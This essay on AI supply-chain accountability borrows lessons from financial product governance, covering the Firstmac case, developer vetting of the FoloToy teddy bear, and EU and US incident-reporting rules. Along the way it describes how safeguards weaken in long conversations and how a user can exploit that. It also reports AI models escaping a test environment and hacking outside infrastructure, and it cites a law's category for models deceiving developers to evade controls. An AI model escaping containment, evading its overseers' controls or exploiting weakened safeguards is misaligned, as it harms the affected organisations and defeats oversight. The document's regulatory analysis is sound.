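In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the fall may be due to a harder test, since the researchers raised the standard for several indicators. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power it used for training.

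Companies disclosed less about how people use their models, and with what effects, than about most other subjects. They published many evaluations, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A software firm that sees a high score on a law exam therefore can't tell whether the score reflects legal ability or training on the same questions.

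Companies that had signed the code of practice scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more on downstream subjects such as usage policies. The code was only a few months old, so companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, and business customers may be better at demanding information than consumers.

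The index measures only public information. A developer with a low score might still tell its paying customers a great deal in private, just as an insurer does not have to publish what it sends to brokers. To find out, a reviewer would have to ask the integrators what they received, as the FCA asked distributors.

The companies that build products on these models disclose little about safety either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 widely used AI agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers looked for 45 facts about each agent in public sources and did not test the agents. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four made substantive comments. The researchers found no public information for 56 percent of the safety entries (135 of 240), compared with 17 percent of all entries. They found safety evaluations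 of the agent itself, as opposed to the underlying model, for only four agents.

A lender that wanted to choose among these agents using published safety evidence would have little to compare. A company with a missing entry may still have tested its agent, however, and the index leaves out products built for one field, such as debt advice.

Nearly all the agents depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which would make it hard to copy the UK rule that a distributor must stop selling if it lacks the necessary information. If one of the three developers sent inadequate documents, thousands of products might have to be withdrawn at once, and regulators would probably give way, as the FCA did in 2022. A rule that stopped integrators from launching new products until they had the information would be easier to enforce, because nobody would depend on those products yet.

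### What a developer can reasonably keep secret

Some of the information, such as how a developer chose its data and trained its model, could let competitors copy methods that were expensive to develop. Article 53 therefore protects trade secrets, and the code of practice repeats that protection for cases where an integrator asks for more than the form contains.

UK insurance law lets a manufacturer keep commercially sensitive details of its target market assessment from distributors only if the distributors can still understand the target market and identify customers whom the product does not suit. The AI Act protects trade secrets and provides for integrators to understand a model's limitations, but does not specify what happens when these aims conflict.

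The UK limit would work for AI because the software firm mostly needs to know how the model behaves, not how the developer built it. Any rival could find the fault in long conversations by paying to run enough of them, so keeping it secret protects very little. A developer may be more worried that publishing a failure rate will drive customers to competitors that publish nothing. That worry is reasonable, and it is a reason to require every developer to report the same measurements.

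Security is a better reason to withhold some details. If a developer publishes the exact prompt that gets its model to explain how to produce a nerve agent, people will use it. Barrett and colleagues recommend sharing most documentation publicly but allow developers to leave out details such as security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors or other suitable parties can see them.

The fault in the running example is harder to classify because it is an ordinary defect that a user who knew about it could also exploit, by keeping the assistant talking for 40 messages and then asking for something its instructions forbid. Disclosure still seems right. A determined user can find the fault without any documents, and the software firm can deal with it by ending sessions at 30 messages, which works even against people who know the reason for the limit. By contrast, the software firm could block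 the exact nerve agent wording but probably not every variation of it. For that kind of weakness, the developer could tell integrators how often the model's refusals failed and in what set-up, and give the wording only to auditors.

This distinction would be needed even with confidentiality agreements, because a developer with thousands of customers cannot expect all of them to keep a secret, and an attacker can become a customer. Anything the developer sends to every integrator should therefore be safe for the public to read.

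## Choosing and supervising the firms that reach the customer

Even if a developer tells every integrator about its model's faults, a careless firm can still put the model into a product for the wrong people. Financial regulators disagree about how far the maker of a product should check the firms that sell it. Australian law requires the issuer to take reasonable steps to keep distribution within the target market. The UK regulator proposes making each firm responsible only for its own activities and allowing it to rely on the others until something looks wrong.

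### The Australian duty

Under section 994E of Australia's Corporations Act, an issuer must take reasonable steps that will, or are reasonably likely to, make distribution consistent with the target market determination. Distributors owe a similar duty for their own conduct. Whether steps are reasonable depends on how likely the product is to reach the wrong people and how badly it could hurt them. It also depends on what the firm knows, or ought to know, about those risks and what it can do about them. A distributor does not break the law merely because one customer outside the target market buys the product.

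ASIC checked how 19 issuers were meeting this duty in 2023–24 and published the results as Report 795 in September 2024. The issuers offered high-risk investments, accident and funeral insurance, or medium-sized consumer loans, all with narrow target markets. Eighteen sold directly to customers, and only some of those also used outside distributors, so the findings on outside distributors come from a smaller group.

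Before appointing a distributor, most issuers in that group checked only whether it was solvent, had a licence and had a record of misconduct. Those checks might exclude a dishonest firm, but not an honest one with no access to suitable customers. Two issuers did check that the distributor was likely to reach people in the target market and had the resources to sell the product properly.

Supervision after the appointment was often even weaker. Many issuers only asked distributors to certify that they were complying. Some sent questionnaires but did not follow up when a distributor did not reply or gave generic answers that did not name the product. Issuers did little to check that customers who were supposed to receive personal advice had received it. One accident insurer did better by listening to a random selection of a distributor's calls every month.

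All 19 issuers used questionnaires or knock-out questions to screen customers, but these were sometimes easy to pass. Some showed the qualifying answer next to the question, and some encouraged customers to change their answers after failing. One seller of contracts for difference asked customers who had said they were unemployed to confirm that they could cover their living expenses. By then, ASIC had issued four interim stop orders over the reasonable-steps duty, all involving poor questionnaires. Most issuers also did little or nothing to find out how customers fared after the sale.

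ASIC did see progress since its earlier reviews. Every issuer now had written procedures, and none asked customers to certify outright that they were in the target market. Some issuers had stopped using outside distributors to supervise sales better. That solves the supervision problem but also shuts out distributors that may have been doing a good job.

### The Firstmac case

The Federal Court of Australia gave the first court ruling on the duty in July 2024, in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Firstmac Limited* (2024). Firstmac, a large non-bank lender, distributed term deposits that mostly lasted two years or less and carried a government guarantee of up to A$250,000. It also distributed High Livez, a fund whose value could fall. The fund's issuer, Perpetual, had excluded from the target market anyone who wanted their capital guaranteed or might want to withdraw within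 two years.

Firstmac had been promoting the fund to its term-deposit customers since about 2012, and it continued after the new duties began in October 2021. When a deposit approached maturity, an employee emailed the customer the fund's disclosure document and a form with an option to move the money into High Livez. In August 2022, about five months after ASIC began investigating, Firstmac posted the same document to 751 depositors.

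Firstmac's executives believed that this employee followed a script and told every prospective investor that the fund had no guarantee. In fact, she had stopped phoning customers before emailing them the document, and she sent it even to those who she believed wanted a guarantee. She had received no training on the new rules and never consulted the target market determination. Firstmac had drafted a policy on the new duties, but it only summarised the law, and nobody gave it to staff.

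Justice Downes agreed with Firstmac that the steps need only create a real chance that distribution will match the target market, and that a firm does not have to find the best possible steps. But she held that the steps must come before the firm gives the customer the document. She therefore did not count warnings inside the document, a declaration that investors signed later, or a procedure for handling complaints. Firstmac could instead have asked customers by phone whether they wanted a guarantee or a short investment, and sent nothing to those who said yes to either. It added the question about guarantees to its script in November 2022 and the one about short investments in May 2023.

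The judge said both sides should have leave to appeal. At the penalty stage, Firstmac accepted that it should pay something and disputed only the amount. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Firstmac Limited (Penalty Hearing)* (2025) set the penalty at A$8 million for 831 contraventions, less than the A$25 million ASIC had asked for. Only one recipient had invested in the fund, losing about A$185 of A$50,000, and there was no evidence that the mailing had persuaded them to invest. The judge counted the risk to the other customers as a form of harm.

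The court did not decide how closely an issuer must watch its distributors, because Firstmac was the distributor and Perpetual, the issuer, was not a defendant. But the Act defines reasonable steps in the same way for issuers and distributors, and ASIC cites the judgment in its advice to issuers. An issuer that trusts a distributor's written procedures without checking what the distributor's staff do makes much the same mistake as Firstmac's executives.

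### The UK proposal

The FCA's consultation paper *Consumer Duty* (CP26/23, 2026) would require less of manufacturers. Some firms had complained that the Consumer Duty seemed to make them police everyone else in the distribution chain. The FCA already tells firms in its guidance that they generally need not do this, and it now wants to put that in its rules. A firm would be responsible only for its own role and activities, unless another rule or a contract required more. It would still carry out proportionate checks before choosing to work with another firm.

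A firm could also reasonably rely on information from another firm and on what that firm says it has done. For example, an investment manager might design ready-made portfolios that a financial adviser recommends to clients. The adviser could rely on the manager's risk rating and description of the target market, and the manager could rely on the adviser to judge which clients a portfolio suits.

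A firm may rely on another firm only if it acts in good faith and has not learned anything that clearly indicates the other firm may be causing harm. If complaints about a product build up, the firms should work out whether the fault lies in the product or in how the distributor sells it. A firm that finds a problem elsewhere in the chain should consider what it can reasonably do, including raising it with the firm responsible. It would have to notify the FCA only of material concerns, and could first ask the other firm for an explanation.

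These are still proposals. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and the FCA expects to publish its response and make any new rules in the first quarter of 2027.

Some firms wanted the FCA to go further and exclude wholesale firms, which often have no direct dealings with ordinary customers. The FCA refused because making distributors alone responsible could undermine confidence and accountability across the chain. Firms had also told the FCA that passing information along the chain was one of the hardest parts of the Duty, and the FCA doubted that making distributors solely responsible would fix this. It might well make it worse, since a manufacturer with no responsibility for the outcome would have less reason to send the distributor useful information.

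Reliance can go wrong, as it did when many UK insurance distributors kept selling products without proper information about their value. The proposal allows only reasonable reliance, but firms and the regulator may disagree about what is reasonable.

The proposal also works best when the FCA supervises both firms. In the consultation paper's payments example, a regulated firm distributes its service through a business outside the FCA's remit, and payments law makes the regulated firm responsible for ensuring that the other business delivers good outcomes. Most companies that build products on AI models are closer to that unregulated business than to an authorised financial adviser.

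### How developers check their customers

Until 2022, OpenAI required customers to have their applications reviewed and approved before launch. In early 2026 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested how easily a would-be toymaker could get access to leading models. *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, by Gadget Review, reports that the group signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc."

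Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked PIRG only for basic details, such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG would use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each.

*Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (2026) reports that Anthropic's platform was one of the three. Anthropic's usage policy has guidelines for products for minors, so admitting a toymaker was not necessarily a mistake. But nobody can properly test a children's toy in 15 minutes. Asking about the intended use protects children only if the developer acts on the answer.

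Developers sometimes make stricter checks. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for government-issued identification before they could use some of its most advanced models. This makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name, but it does not show what the customer is building.

Once a customer has access, the developer can look for misuse in the traffic passing through its servers. OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that flag particular kinds of content, to help detect harm to minors. These can catch an explicit conversation, but a question about where to find matches looks much the same from an adult as from a five-year-old. If the toymaker has told the developer that its product is for children, the developer can apply stricter filters to all of the product's traffic.

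The developer's strongest sanction is to suspend the account. Suspension takes effect immediately if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but it can hurt people who rely on the product. If the developer in the running example cut off the software firm overnight, borrowers would lose their debt-advice assistant, including those with a payment due the next morning. Unless the danger is urgent, the developer could first stop the software firm from adding new users and give it a short deadline to fix the problem.

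Many firms get their models through a cloud platform, such as those run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rather than directly from the developer. The platform has the customer's name and payment details, while the developer may know very little about the customer. A firm banned by one seller might be able to buy the same model from another. ASIC found a similar gap in Australia, where some issuers screened their own customers with a questionnaire but did not require outside distributors to use it. ASIC thought distributors that did not use the questionnaire should have other controls. A developer could require each platform to ask its customers the same questions the developer asks its own, and to enforce the developer's bans.

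### FoloToy's teddy bear

PIRG's interest in toymakers came from its earlier tests of toys with built-in chatbots, described in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One of the toys was Kumma, a US$99 teddy bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy. The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, although owners could switch to other companies' models.

Running on GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In longer conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sexual practices in detail and raised some that the researchers had not mentioned. The researchers had introduced the subject and sometimes pressed it, and they thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. When they switched the bear to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match.

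Two other toys in the tests had stronger safeguards, although they also seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's models. One of them, a robot called Miko 3, usually retained nothing from one question to the next, so a conversation could not drift towards a forbidden subject. The toymaker's choices therefore seem to have made a large difference. But any toymaker would also have needed to know that OpenAI's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as OpenAI had publicly acknowledged in August 2025.

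Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI why it let other firms build children's products on models that it did not allow children under 13 to use. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require those firms to keep minors safe. It also said it gives firms some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues could not find out whether toymakers had to use the tools.

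OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week of the report's release (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*, 2025). FoloToy withdrew its AI toys from sale, reviewed them for a week and then resumed sales. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a December 2025 news story, reports that when PIRG retested Kumma, FoloToy's bear, it no longer gave the answers about matches or sex. The public report and the suspension probably pushed FoloToy to act, although the newer models it was advertising may also have improved the bear's answers.

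Nobody outside the two companies knows whether the suspension held. When sales resumed, FoloToy's website offered owners a choice of two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. OpenAI later told PIRG that FoloToy was still banned. FoloToy may have falsely claimed to offer GPT-5.1, or it may have opened a new account. It may also have been using a model that OpenAI had published for anyone to download and advertising it as GPT-5.1.

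### What each standard would have required

Neither country's financial rules apply to AI toys, but the table shows what OpenAI might have had to do if similar rules had covered its relationship with FoloToy.

| Stage | Australian duty | UK proposal |
|---|---|---|
| FoloToy applies for access | Ask who the product is for; check that FoloToy can make it safe for children and has tested long conversations | Make proportionate checks; tell FoloToy that safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
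| The bear is on sale | Test a sample of children's products, or require independent tests | Monitor its own service; rely on FoloToy for the bear's safety unless there are warning signs |
| PIRG publishes its findings | Stop access until FoloToy fixes the bear; check other toymakers for the same fault | Find out whether the model or the bear is at fault; fix its own part and raise the rest with FoloToy |
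| FoloToy wants to return | Test the bear again before restoring access | Accept FoloToy's account of the repairs if that is reasonable after what happened |

OpenAI's actual response was closest to the UK column. It left safety to the toymaker and acted quickly once it had clear evidence of a problem. But that evidence came from a consumer group that had bought the bear and talked to it, and by then any child who owned one could have heard the same answers.

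OpenAI also had little reason to rely on FoloToy. FoloToy's website, unlike some competitors' sites, did not even claim that the bear had strong safeguards. If FoloToy only accepted OpenAI's terms, that would be the kind of self-certification ASIC considers unlikely to be enough.

Under the UK proposal, a firm loses the right to rely on others when it learns of worrying information, and a developer that asks its customers nothing will learn less. The Australian duty also covers what a firm ought to know, so the developer could not avoid responsibility by failing to ask. Failing to ask is less of a problem in UK finance because the FCA can inspect the distributor itself, whereas no regulator was checking what the teddy bear would say before it went on sale.

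The Australian duty is therefore a better fit for the developer's relationship with an unregulated integrator. Other relationships in the same chain may need less checking. In the running example, the software firm could reasonably rely on the lender to identify customers who are too ill to use the assistant, because the lender already has duties to vulnerable customers and the FCA supervises it. The lender should be more cautious about relying on the software firm's claim that the assistant works, because probably no regulator has checked it.

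The Australian duty requires only steps that a firm is reasonably able to take, and it requires more where the possible harm is greater. A similar duty would help address developers' likely objection that they have far too many customers to supervise like this. Suppose a developer has 100,000 business customers, and 2 percent say their products are for children or for people in financial difficulty. A four-hour review of each of those 2,000 firms would take 8,000 hours, or about a year's work for five full-time employees. The other 98,000 firms could get access after answering a few questions.

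Some firms would lie on the form. The developer could catch some of them by buying a few products each month and looking for traffic that does not match the stated use. A false answer would also give the developer a clear reason to close the account and would help show later who was at fault.

The reviewer would not need expertise in debt or child development. For the debt-advice assistant, she could ask who checked the legal material, whether the firm had tested conversations of more than 30 messages, and when staff take over. The two Australian issuers that took more care asked similar questions about their distributors' resources and access to suitable customers.

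A stronger objection is that developers compete with some of their customers. A developer that sells its own debt-advice product could use the review to learn about a rival's plans or reject the rival on a pretext. It might also decide that supervising small firms is not worthwhile and stop serving them, as some Australian issuers did with outside distributors. To reduce these risks, developers could publish their criteria, give reasons for refusals and accept reviews by independent testers. An independent review would also save an integrator from repeating the process with every developer whose model it uses. Such a review would have been useful in the case of Kumma, because OpenAI's ban did not stop the bear from running on Mistral's model.

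### Once a model's weights are public

Most of these measures depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with suitable equipment can run a copy, and the developer cannot see that copy's conversations or suspend its users. If FoloToy did switch to a downloaded model, OpenAI's ban could no longer affect that version of the bear.

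The developer's most important decision is therefore whether to publish the weights. It can first offer the model on its own servers, see how customers use it, and test how easily further training removes its safeguards. In the Firstmac case, only steps taken before the company sent out the document counted. It makes sense for developers to act before publishing weights too, because afterwards they can do little to influence who uses them.

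The developer still has a few weaker options. It can put conditions in the licence and take legal action against a firm that breaks them, if it can find the firm. It can ask people to identify themselves before downloading the model, although someone who has the file can pass it on. It can also publish a safer version and warn users about faults in the old one, but it cannot make them switch.

Other companies may have more control at that stage. Many firms do not own the equipment to run a large model, so they rent it from a hosting company, which can check its customers and close their accounts. If the software firm in the running example built its assistant on a downloaded model, the developer might never know that the assistant existed. The lender would still know, and it could refuse to offer the assistant to borrowers until the software firm had shown that it worked in long conversations,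 just as a shop can ask for test results before it stocks a toy.

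## Monitoring outcomes and reporting back

A lender that tests the assistant carefully before launch still cannot be sure how it will behave a year later, because the developer may update the model or customers may ask questions that nobody tested. Financial firms face the same uncertainty about their products, so they have to keep reviewing a product for as long as they sell it, and the distributor has to tell the manufacturer what it learns.

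### How the loop works in finance

ESMA expects distributors to review products using quantitative and qualitative evidence, such as complaints, sales outside the target market, client surveys and the way clients trade online. They must decide beforehand what information would reliably show whether a product has reached the right people. In a draft of its 2023 guidelines, ESMA suggested asking extra questions of clients who had bought without advice. Many firms objected that this would be expensive and produce unreliable answers. ESMA dropped the suggestion but still requires firms to have enough information for these reviews.

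The distributor then sends the manufacturer information about its sales and, where appropriate, the results of its own reviews. For example, it might sell the six-year structured product to 500 clients, 60 of them outside the positive target market. For 45 of the 60, an adviser used the product to diversify a portfolio that, as a whole, still suits the client, and the distributor does not have to report those sales. The other 15 clients need their money within six years, which puts them in the negative target market, so the distributor must report the sales to them. The distributor can report most of this information as totals, but ESMA wants details about a particular product if, for example, the distributor concludes that the product's target market was wrong.

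Under the European Commission's delegated directive, the manufacturer decides how often to review a product, depending on factors such as its complexity and novelty. It must also review the product before issuing more of it, and whenever it learns of an event that could materially affect the risk to investors. It must identify the crucial events in advance, which for the structured product include a share losing half its value and financial trouble at the bank that owes the payment. ESMA accepts that manufacturers may review some simple products less often, largely in response to complaints and market events.

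The directive lists eight possible responses to a crucial event. The manufacturer can inform clients or distributors, change its approval process, stop issuing the product, or change the product to avoid unfair contract terms. It can also reconsider its sales channels, ask a distributor to change how it sells the product, end its relationship with the distributor, or inform the regulator.

Several of these measures help future buyers more than existing ones. The 15 clients who need their money early already own the structured product, so they gain nothing if the manufacturer stops issuing it. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also help existing users, but only after it learns of the fault.

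### Reporting without being asked

ESMA found that many distributors reported to manufacturers only on request, so under its 2023 guidelines, distributors should send relevant information without being asked. Waiting for a request can leave problems unreported, because a manufacturer that does not know about a problem has no reason to ask about it.

Many firms opposed this change. Some feared they would have to report every sale, even to manufacturers with which they had no business relationship. Others thought collecting the information was the manufacturer's job. Some pointed out that certain fund managers fall outside MiFID II and might have no use for the reports. ESMA kept the new duty but clarified that it covers only reports to manufacturers subject to MiFID II.

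The guidelines address the concern about reporting individual sales by letting distributors report totals. However, they leave the distributor to judge what is relevant, which is difficult for a firm that sees only its own customers. A complaint that looks trivial to one bank may be the twentieth of its kind for the manufacturer. ESMA lists as good practice that the manufacturer and distributor agree in their contract what information they will exchange, when and by what means, which reduces the guesswork.

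### Data that firms collect and never use

UK firms have told the FCA that they struggle to work out what information they need under the Consumer Duty. Some therefore collect large amounts of data from other firms in the chain and never use it. The data also arrives in inconsistent formats, and the quality of the answers varies. The FCA's 2026 consultation paper gives no figures for this waste, and firms that want lighter rules have a reason to emphasise it. Their account is still plausible, because a firm that is unsure what its regulator expects will tend to request more data than it needs.

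The FCA proposes a new rule to help firms focus on information useful for judging customers' outcomes. Under its draft guidance, firms would look mainly for trends across the target market instead of examining individual cases. A firm would not have to collect data it already has from another source, or data that does not help it understand its own effect on customers. It could gather less data about an established product than about a new one, and talk to a few important partners instead of sending everyone a long survey.

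The FCA does not want to prescribe one dataset for every market because that could discourage better methods, but it supports templates that trade bodies develop. It also plans to study whether sharing information leads to changes that benefit customers, so the value of the existing reports remains uncertain.

Monitoring information is useful when it could lead a firm to do something differently, as one of the FCA's examples shows. A lender offers a short-term loan through a broker to people who have difficulty borrowing elsewhere. The lender checks whether customers with little money to spare keep extending their loans and paying late fees. If its own charges are part of the cause, it can change them. The broker asks the lender which applications it declined and which customers cancelled soon afterwards, because a high number could mean that the broker is sending the wrong people.

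The same test would suit a model developer, which could not read monthly reports from 100,000 business customers. It could ask them to report only a few kinds of event, such as a change in behaviour after a model update. This is compatible with ESMA's approach. Customers would report without waiting for a request, but the developer would have told them in advance what to look for.

### What the developer can see for itself

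A fund manager learns about customers mainly through distributors, but a model developer can sometimes observe its product in use, depending on how people access the model. The table describes typical arrangements, though individual contracts differ.

| How people reach the model | What the developer can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | Conversations and users' ratings, within the limits of its privacy terms | Whether the user followed the advice and what happened next |
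| An integrator's product, connected directly to the developer's servers | The integrator's instructions, the messages and the answers, for as long as the developer keeps them | Who the end user is, and any complaint she makes to the deployer |
| The same connection under a no-retention contract | Each request while the model processes it, and often the results of automatic safety checks | Past conversations, so it cannot go back and look for a fault |
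| A cloud reseller | Often only total usage and revenue | The conversations, and often the name of the integrator |
| Downloaded weights | Download counts, published research and news reports | All conversations, and most of the firms that use the model |

Amazon has told customers of Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, that the developers of those models cannot see customers' prompts or the models' answers.

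EU investment law deals with a similar gap. When several firms stand between the manufacturer and the client, each intermediary must make sure that product information reaches the final distributor. If the manufacturer needs sales information to meet its own duties, the intermediary must enable it to get that information. The firm that deals directly with the client keeps ultimate responsibility for the distributor's duties. Under a comparable rule, a cloud platform could tell the developer how many customers use the model for consumer finance and how many faults they have reported in each version, but it would not have to hand over conversations.

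### Studying use without reading conversations

Developers can also study conversations without having employees read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Anthropic's method in *Clio*. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size, so that one person's unusual conversations do not become their own category. In a million conversations with Claude, the largest category was building web and mobile applications, at about 10 percent. The researchers also tested the system on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy.

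OpenAI has published similar research. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automatic classifiers to label about 1.1 million conversations without anyone reading them. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80 percent of use. The study covered only consumer accounts, so it would have missed a product like the debt-advice assistant.

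These methods can show a developer that thousands of people ask about debt, which might surprise it and prompt more testing. They can also reveal a group of conversations in which users keep objecting to the answers. But they mostly measure what people talk about, and a conversation with a wrong figure can look the same as one with the right figure.

### A wrong balance and a thousand customers

Suppose the lender's app gives the assistant each customer's balance from the last monthly statement. At first, the assistant asks whether the customer has paid anything since. After the developer updates the model, the assistant often skips that question and presents the old balance as the current one. Over two months, 6,000 customers use it, and it tells 1,000 of them that they owe £150 more than they do. Some pay the extra £150 and fall behind with their rent.

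The developer could read every one of these conversations without noticing the mistake, because the answers are polite, the arithmetic is correct, and the missing payment never comes up. The software firm has no record of the payment either, and its tests may use invented customers whose balances never change.

The lender has the right figure in its accounts. But if one in a hundred affected customers complains, the lender receives ten complaints in two months, mixed in with hundreds of other disputes about balances. Different employees correct each balance and close the case, while the other 990 customers still have the wrong figure.

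If the software firm supplies the same assistant to eight similar lenders, there may be 80 such complaints in total. That would be enough to show a pattern, but only if the lenders passed them on.

The lender could check for errors without waiting for complaints by picking 30 of the 6,000 conversations at random and comparing the balances in them with its own records. About five of the 30 would contain a wrong balance, and the chance of finding none is less than half a percent. The check would take an employee perhaps an afternoon and is more useful than keeping all 6,000 transcripts unread. Few of the Australian issuers in ASIC's 2024 review made much effort of this kind to find out how customers fared.

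Once the lender knows, the software firm can add an instruction to ask about recent payments. The firm should also tell the developer, because the same update may have made other products skip questions, and only the developer can check whether it did. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that firms need a way to report problems back up the supply chain to the supplier best placed to fix them.

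### What AI law requires firms to report

The EU's AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents. For AI systems, these are incidents or malfunctions that lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm can be indirect, such as when a doctor relies on a system's wrong analysis of a scan.

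The duties for deployers and system providers cover only high-risk systems, so they do not apply before December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the duties would work:

- A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours, and then the authorities. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.
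- The provider must report to the authorities within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first.
- The provider must investigate. It may not change the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities.

The last of these duties is harder to meet when different companies supply the model and the system. The draft counts software updates among the changes that could matter. A developer that doesn't know about the incident might update its model soon afterwards, leaving the software firm unable to reproduce what happened. The software firm should therefore use a fixed version of the model where the developer offers one, and ask the developer to keep old versions available for investigations.

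Developers have a separate duty under Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's template for these reports and notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the voluntary code of practice, developers also have reporting deadlines and should tell downstream firms and users how to report incidents to them. The software firm then knows where to send its report, but the code does not oblige it to send one.

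A recent case has tested how far the developer's duty extends. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable, but future ones may not be. Euronews reports in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

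American state laws concentrate on more extreme events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

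- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality. The law defines such a risk as one of a single incident, involving dangers such as weapons or cyberattacks, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.
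- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows 72 hours for reporting. Neither law requires the software firm or the lender to report anything.

The table shows how these rules apply to possible harms in the running example, assuming the developer's model is advanced enough to fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules and both state laws.

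| Harm | EU rules for high-risk systems | EU rules for models with systemic risk | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant overstates 1,000 customers' debts by £150 | No, because explaining debts is not a high-risk use | Probably not | No |
| A borrower pays her credit card first and loses her rented flat | No, for the same reason | Unclear, and the developer would first have to hear about it | No |
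| The assistant estimates what people can afford, and the lender's credit decisions shut out certain neighbourhoods | Yes, if this happens on a large scale | Possibly, if the developer learns that its model contributed | No |
| A customer in distress receives harmful replies and dies | No, unless the assistant also has a high-risk use | Probably, if the developer learns that its model contributed | Generally not |
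| Someone steals the model's weights and uses them to injure people | No, because the assistant is not involved | Yes | Yes |

Extending the high-risk rules to the assistant would not be enough to cover the wrong balances. The Commission's draft considers damage to property serious if the owner can no longer use the property as intended, and suggests that the loss should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. That test suits physical damage better than an overpaid loan. The draft also mentions effects on people's livelihoods, so an eviction might count, but most of the 1,000 customers would only lose £150 for a few weeks.

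The Act's category of widespread infringements covers unlawful acts that harm people's collective interests in several countries. This might include many small losses, but under the draft, a firm has to report a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident. Banks would have even less to report about credit-scoring systems. They already have to report major technology failures under another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, so the draft limits their additional duty for these systems to breaches of fundamental rights.

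High thresholds make sense for reports to a public authority, which could not deal with every wrong answer from every chatbot. The draft warns that too broad a duty would bring in reports that require no action. But a product manufacturer in finance also hears about trends that would never interest the police or an emergency office. AI law has no general equivalent of this reporting for products outside the high-risk category. In the UK, the Consumer Duty would require the lender to act on the wrong balances. The lender might then report them to the software firm to get the product fixed, but the software firm has no matching legal duty to tell the developer.

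### Privacy and business secrets

Borrowers may tell the assistant about an illness, a divorce or a gambling problem, and they probably do not expect the company that trained the model to study what they wrote. This is a reason not to send the developer every conversation, even though doing so would be the easiest way to help it find faults.

Brown discusses the legal side of this problem. Companies that sell AI as an online service commonly ask their business customers for permission to use the data to improve their products. Their terms may describe them as processors, which handle personal data on someone else's behalf. But if they use the data for their own purposes, they may in fact be controllers, which have heavier duties under data protection law. To use health data, they would probably need the person's explicit consent. A developer has no direct contact with the borrower, so it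 would depend on the lender to explain the request and obtain her consent. A borrower who urgently needs help with her debts may also feel unable to refuse.

Reporting totals avoids much of this difficulty, and distributors in finance already do it. The lender can report that the assistant gave the wrong balance in five of 30 conversations without naming anyone. Firms need to take some care with small numbers, since a report about the only customer in a village with a particular illness could identify her.

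The developer can see from totals that a problem exists but cannot use them to reproduce the fault. The software firm can solve this by writing a test conversation with an invented customer who had a statement balance of £460 and has since paid £150. The firm checks that the assistant repeats the error by saying she still owes £460. The developer can then run the same conversation on the old and new versions of the model. It needs the version number and the relevant instructions, but no real person's data.

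Including its instructions in a fault report could expose the software firm's business secrets. The instructions may be a large part of what the firm sells, and the developer may offer a competing product. The firm can share only the instructions needed to trigger the fault, which will often be a few lines. A contract can also forbid the developer from using fault reports to design rival products, although a breach would be hard for the firm to prove.

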